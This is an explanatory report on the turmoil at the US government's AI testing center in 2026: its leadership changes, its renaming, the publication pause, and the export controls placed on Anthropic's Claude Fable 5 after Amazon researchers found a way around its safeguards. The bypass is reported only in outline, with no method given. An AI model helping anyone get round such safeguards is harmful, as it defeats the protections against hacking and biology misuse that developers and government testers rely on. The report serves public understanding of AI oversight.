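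According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The center already tested hacking ability, so these agencies were taking over a large part of its subject.

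A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the center continue its work and publish its research where possible. He valued its public reports because they compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

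The pause was not complete. NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its later name and lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Officials may have relaxed the instruction, or it may have applied mainly to American models. A focus on American models would suit the administration, since reports on Chinese models rarely embarrass American companies. But the center already had less to publish about American models, because its agreements with their developers let both sides keep results confidential.

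The reported reason for the pause was the executive order, which came out of the argument over Mythos and national security. No account links the pause to Burns.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop dangerous uses. The company considered it similar in ability to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards on hacking and biology, to a few trusted organizations.

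Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and warned the administration. On 12 June Lutnick, at Trump's direction, told Dario Amodei that Anthropic would receive a letter imposing export controls. The government barred all foreign nationals from access, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, the Center for AI Safety reported. In practice, Anthropic had to shut the model off for everyone. When Amodei pointed out that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the aim, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

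Cybersecurity experts disputed the decision on technical grounds, writing to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that people could get around Fable's safeguards but said they were stronger than any a developer had deployed before. However, the company had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have been a serious problem by its own standards.

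The center judged Anthropic's fixes. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Anthropic sent engineers to show that it had already solved the problem. The center and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more, the US official told Axios. The heads of several agencies then gradually gave their approval, and the models returned on 1 July.

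Anthropic gave a more flattering account, which Mitchell quoted in July. It said the center's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and found them "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the researchers thought the safeguards were very good but still wanted improvements before the models went back online. Both sides had something to gain, since Anthropic needed to reassure customers and the official needed to justify keeping the models offline for nearly three weeks. A full public report would have helped settle the question, but the center was then under instructions not to publish its reviews.

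The center still could not license a model, but in June its technical judgment helped determine when a company could sell one. This makes the conflict-of-interest concern about Burns more serious in hindsight. If he had remained director, Commerce would have had to authorize him to take part in the center's most important task that summer or give the task to someone else.

Burns's absence may also have been a disadvantage. Anthropic relied on its co-founder Tom Brown to go through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists. Burns could have followed that discussion in detail, while Fall may have needed his staff to interpret it. There is no evidence that this affected the outcome.

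### Fall's resignation

On Monday 20 July, Mitchell reported, citing two sources, that Fall had resigned. Commerce confirmed it that day without giving a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting director of the center. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), had run NIST for less than three weeks.

Some evidence supports the Commerce official's claim that Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary". The same official told Axios that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If that is accurate, the search began almost as soon as he took office. Fall also does not seem to have left for another job. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, did not announce him as vice president of its economic security and technology department until 13 October (CSIS, 2026).

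But Commerce gave no hint of this in April, and the May announcement called him simply "CAISI Director." Commerce does use "acting" when it applies, as it did for Raman in July.

The handover also seems inconsistent with a long-standing plan. Commerce had three months to find a permanent director and had none when Fall left. The official expected to announce one "in the coming weeks", but sixteen weeks later, in early November, Commerce still had not.

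Fall and Commerce may have privately agreed that he would serve briefly, or he may have meant to stay and changed his mind after the executive order reduced the center's role. The search for candidates fits either explanation, because Fall could have told Raman early in July that he was leaving. The claim that the job was always temporary is unproven without a comment from Fall or a dated appointment document, and the April and May statements count against it.

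### A new name and closer White House control

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The companies and the public therefore had no published description of the role the center would play.

That autumn the administration renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. Researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people, so the new name makes the center's mission sound more exotic than it is. NIST also retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence*, and last revised the page on 30 September. It is unclear exactly when the center was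 renamed, but Reuters was using the new name by 12 October.

The name change seems to have had little effect on the center's formal duties. NIST's list of the center's tasks closely follows the June 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Control over the center was changing more than its duties. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He chose four officials to lead it, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force has no legal authority. Trump also made Clayton his AI czar, with the job of coordinating AI policy for the whole government. In May, Commerce had been resisting a plan to put AI testing under the Director of National Intelligence.

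The administration then planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with Commerce. Reuters attributed this account to a report in The Information and could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

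A senior Commerce official said in that report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. Six months before 12 October is mid-April, close to the week in which Burns started and lost the job. If Lutnick made the offer before 20 April, two senior White House officials had already been invited to help run the center when it was about to get a new director, which makes the complaint that senior White House figures had not heard about Burns harder to understand. If he made it afterward, it looks like a concession to White House officials who felt left out. "Six months" is too rough to establish the order, and the official may have had an interest in showing that Commerce had been cooperative.

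On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described the center's new informal reporting line to the White House. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are possible. The center's small budget and uncertain standing had hurt it badly in its contest with the intelligence agencies, but an office that needs the White House's favor would find it hard to publish results the White House dislikes.

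The same story said the center had "stopped publishing its research", which was too sweeping given the GLM-5.2 assessment. On 24 November the center also asked for public comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, measured, for example, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Guidance on running such tests is useful to other evaluators, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model performed.

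Raman was still acting director in early November, and there is no sign that Commerce had chosen a permanent director by early December. By then the center had gone through a removal, a resignation and more than four months under Raman, who also ran all of NIST.

### The government's later relations with Anthropic

After April, civilian officials went from being suspicious of Anthropic to working with it, although the export controls interrupted that work. The Pentagon's leaders hardly changed their attitude toward the company.

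In May Michael announced that Anthropic would not join the companies making AI deals with the Pentagon, according to a reporter's post quoted by Mowshowitz. He also promised that the Pentagon would never again depend on one supplier. But parts of the military seem to have kept using Anthropic's models. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. Around that time, Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 more organizations, although the White House had opposed a smaller expansion in April.

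Commerce, the department that had hired and dropped Burns, imposed the export controls. They were harsher than anything it had previously done to Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety described them as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict a model. But the controls had a stated technical reason, and the government lifted them when its agencies accepted the repairs, so they are poor evidence of the general hostility that critics saw in Burns's removal. The dispute was not purely technical, though, as Axios' sources also mentioned personality clashes and poor communication.

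On 1 September Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Amodei. He replied, "We trust Anthropic," and added that the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration*. His trust seems to have depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Brown had helped repair the relationship in talks with Lutnick and Cairncross, and on 2 September Lutnick introduced him to a meeting of G20 ministers.

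The Pentagon did not follow suit, and a senior official there soon confirmed that its ban on Anthropic still stood, as Axios reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. In the final court rulings, Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, but the D.C. Circuit left in place the designation that covers sales to the Pentagon.

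If Commerce had been choosing a director in September, it might have been less troubled by a candidate's years at Anthropic than the White House reportedly was in April. This is a guess, because Lutnick was talking about Anthropic as a company and nobody asked him about Burns. Michael's place in the Super Intelligence Force also gave one of Anthropic's strongest critics a say in AI policy outside the Pentagon.

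### What happened to Burns

Articles about the center's later troubles mention Burns only in connection with his removal. Neither Mitchell's July article nor The Next Web's reports whether he returned to Anthropic, joined another company or went back to academic research. If Dean Ball was right that Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the government job, returning to the company would not necessarily have restored them.

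### The effects of the removal

The only certain effect of removing Burns is that Fall became director. Fall knew less than Burns about the details of the center's tests but more about government and, unlike Burns, could deal with Anthropic without special permission.

The removal may also have made the post harder to fill. A good candidate in July would have known that the last outside researcher to accept it lost it in four days, that his successor left after three months, and that other agencies had taken over much of the center's work. Any of these could have put people off, and so could a government salary. But no candidate has publicly described turning the job down, and Commerce may have delayed for its own reasons while the White House decided who should control testing. The long vacancy is consistent with Burns's removal having deterred candidates, but it isn't good evidence that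 it did.

There is less reason to blame the removal for the center's loss of influence. The fight with the intelligence agencies grew out of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before Burns started. A respected technical director might have argued Commerce's case better in May, but Burns would have been an awkward advocate because he was new to government and had just left Anthropic. He probably could not have stopped the executive order.
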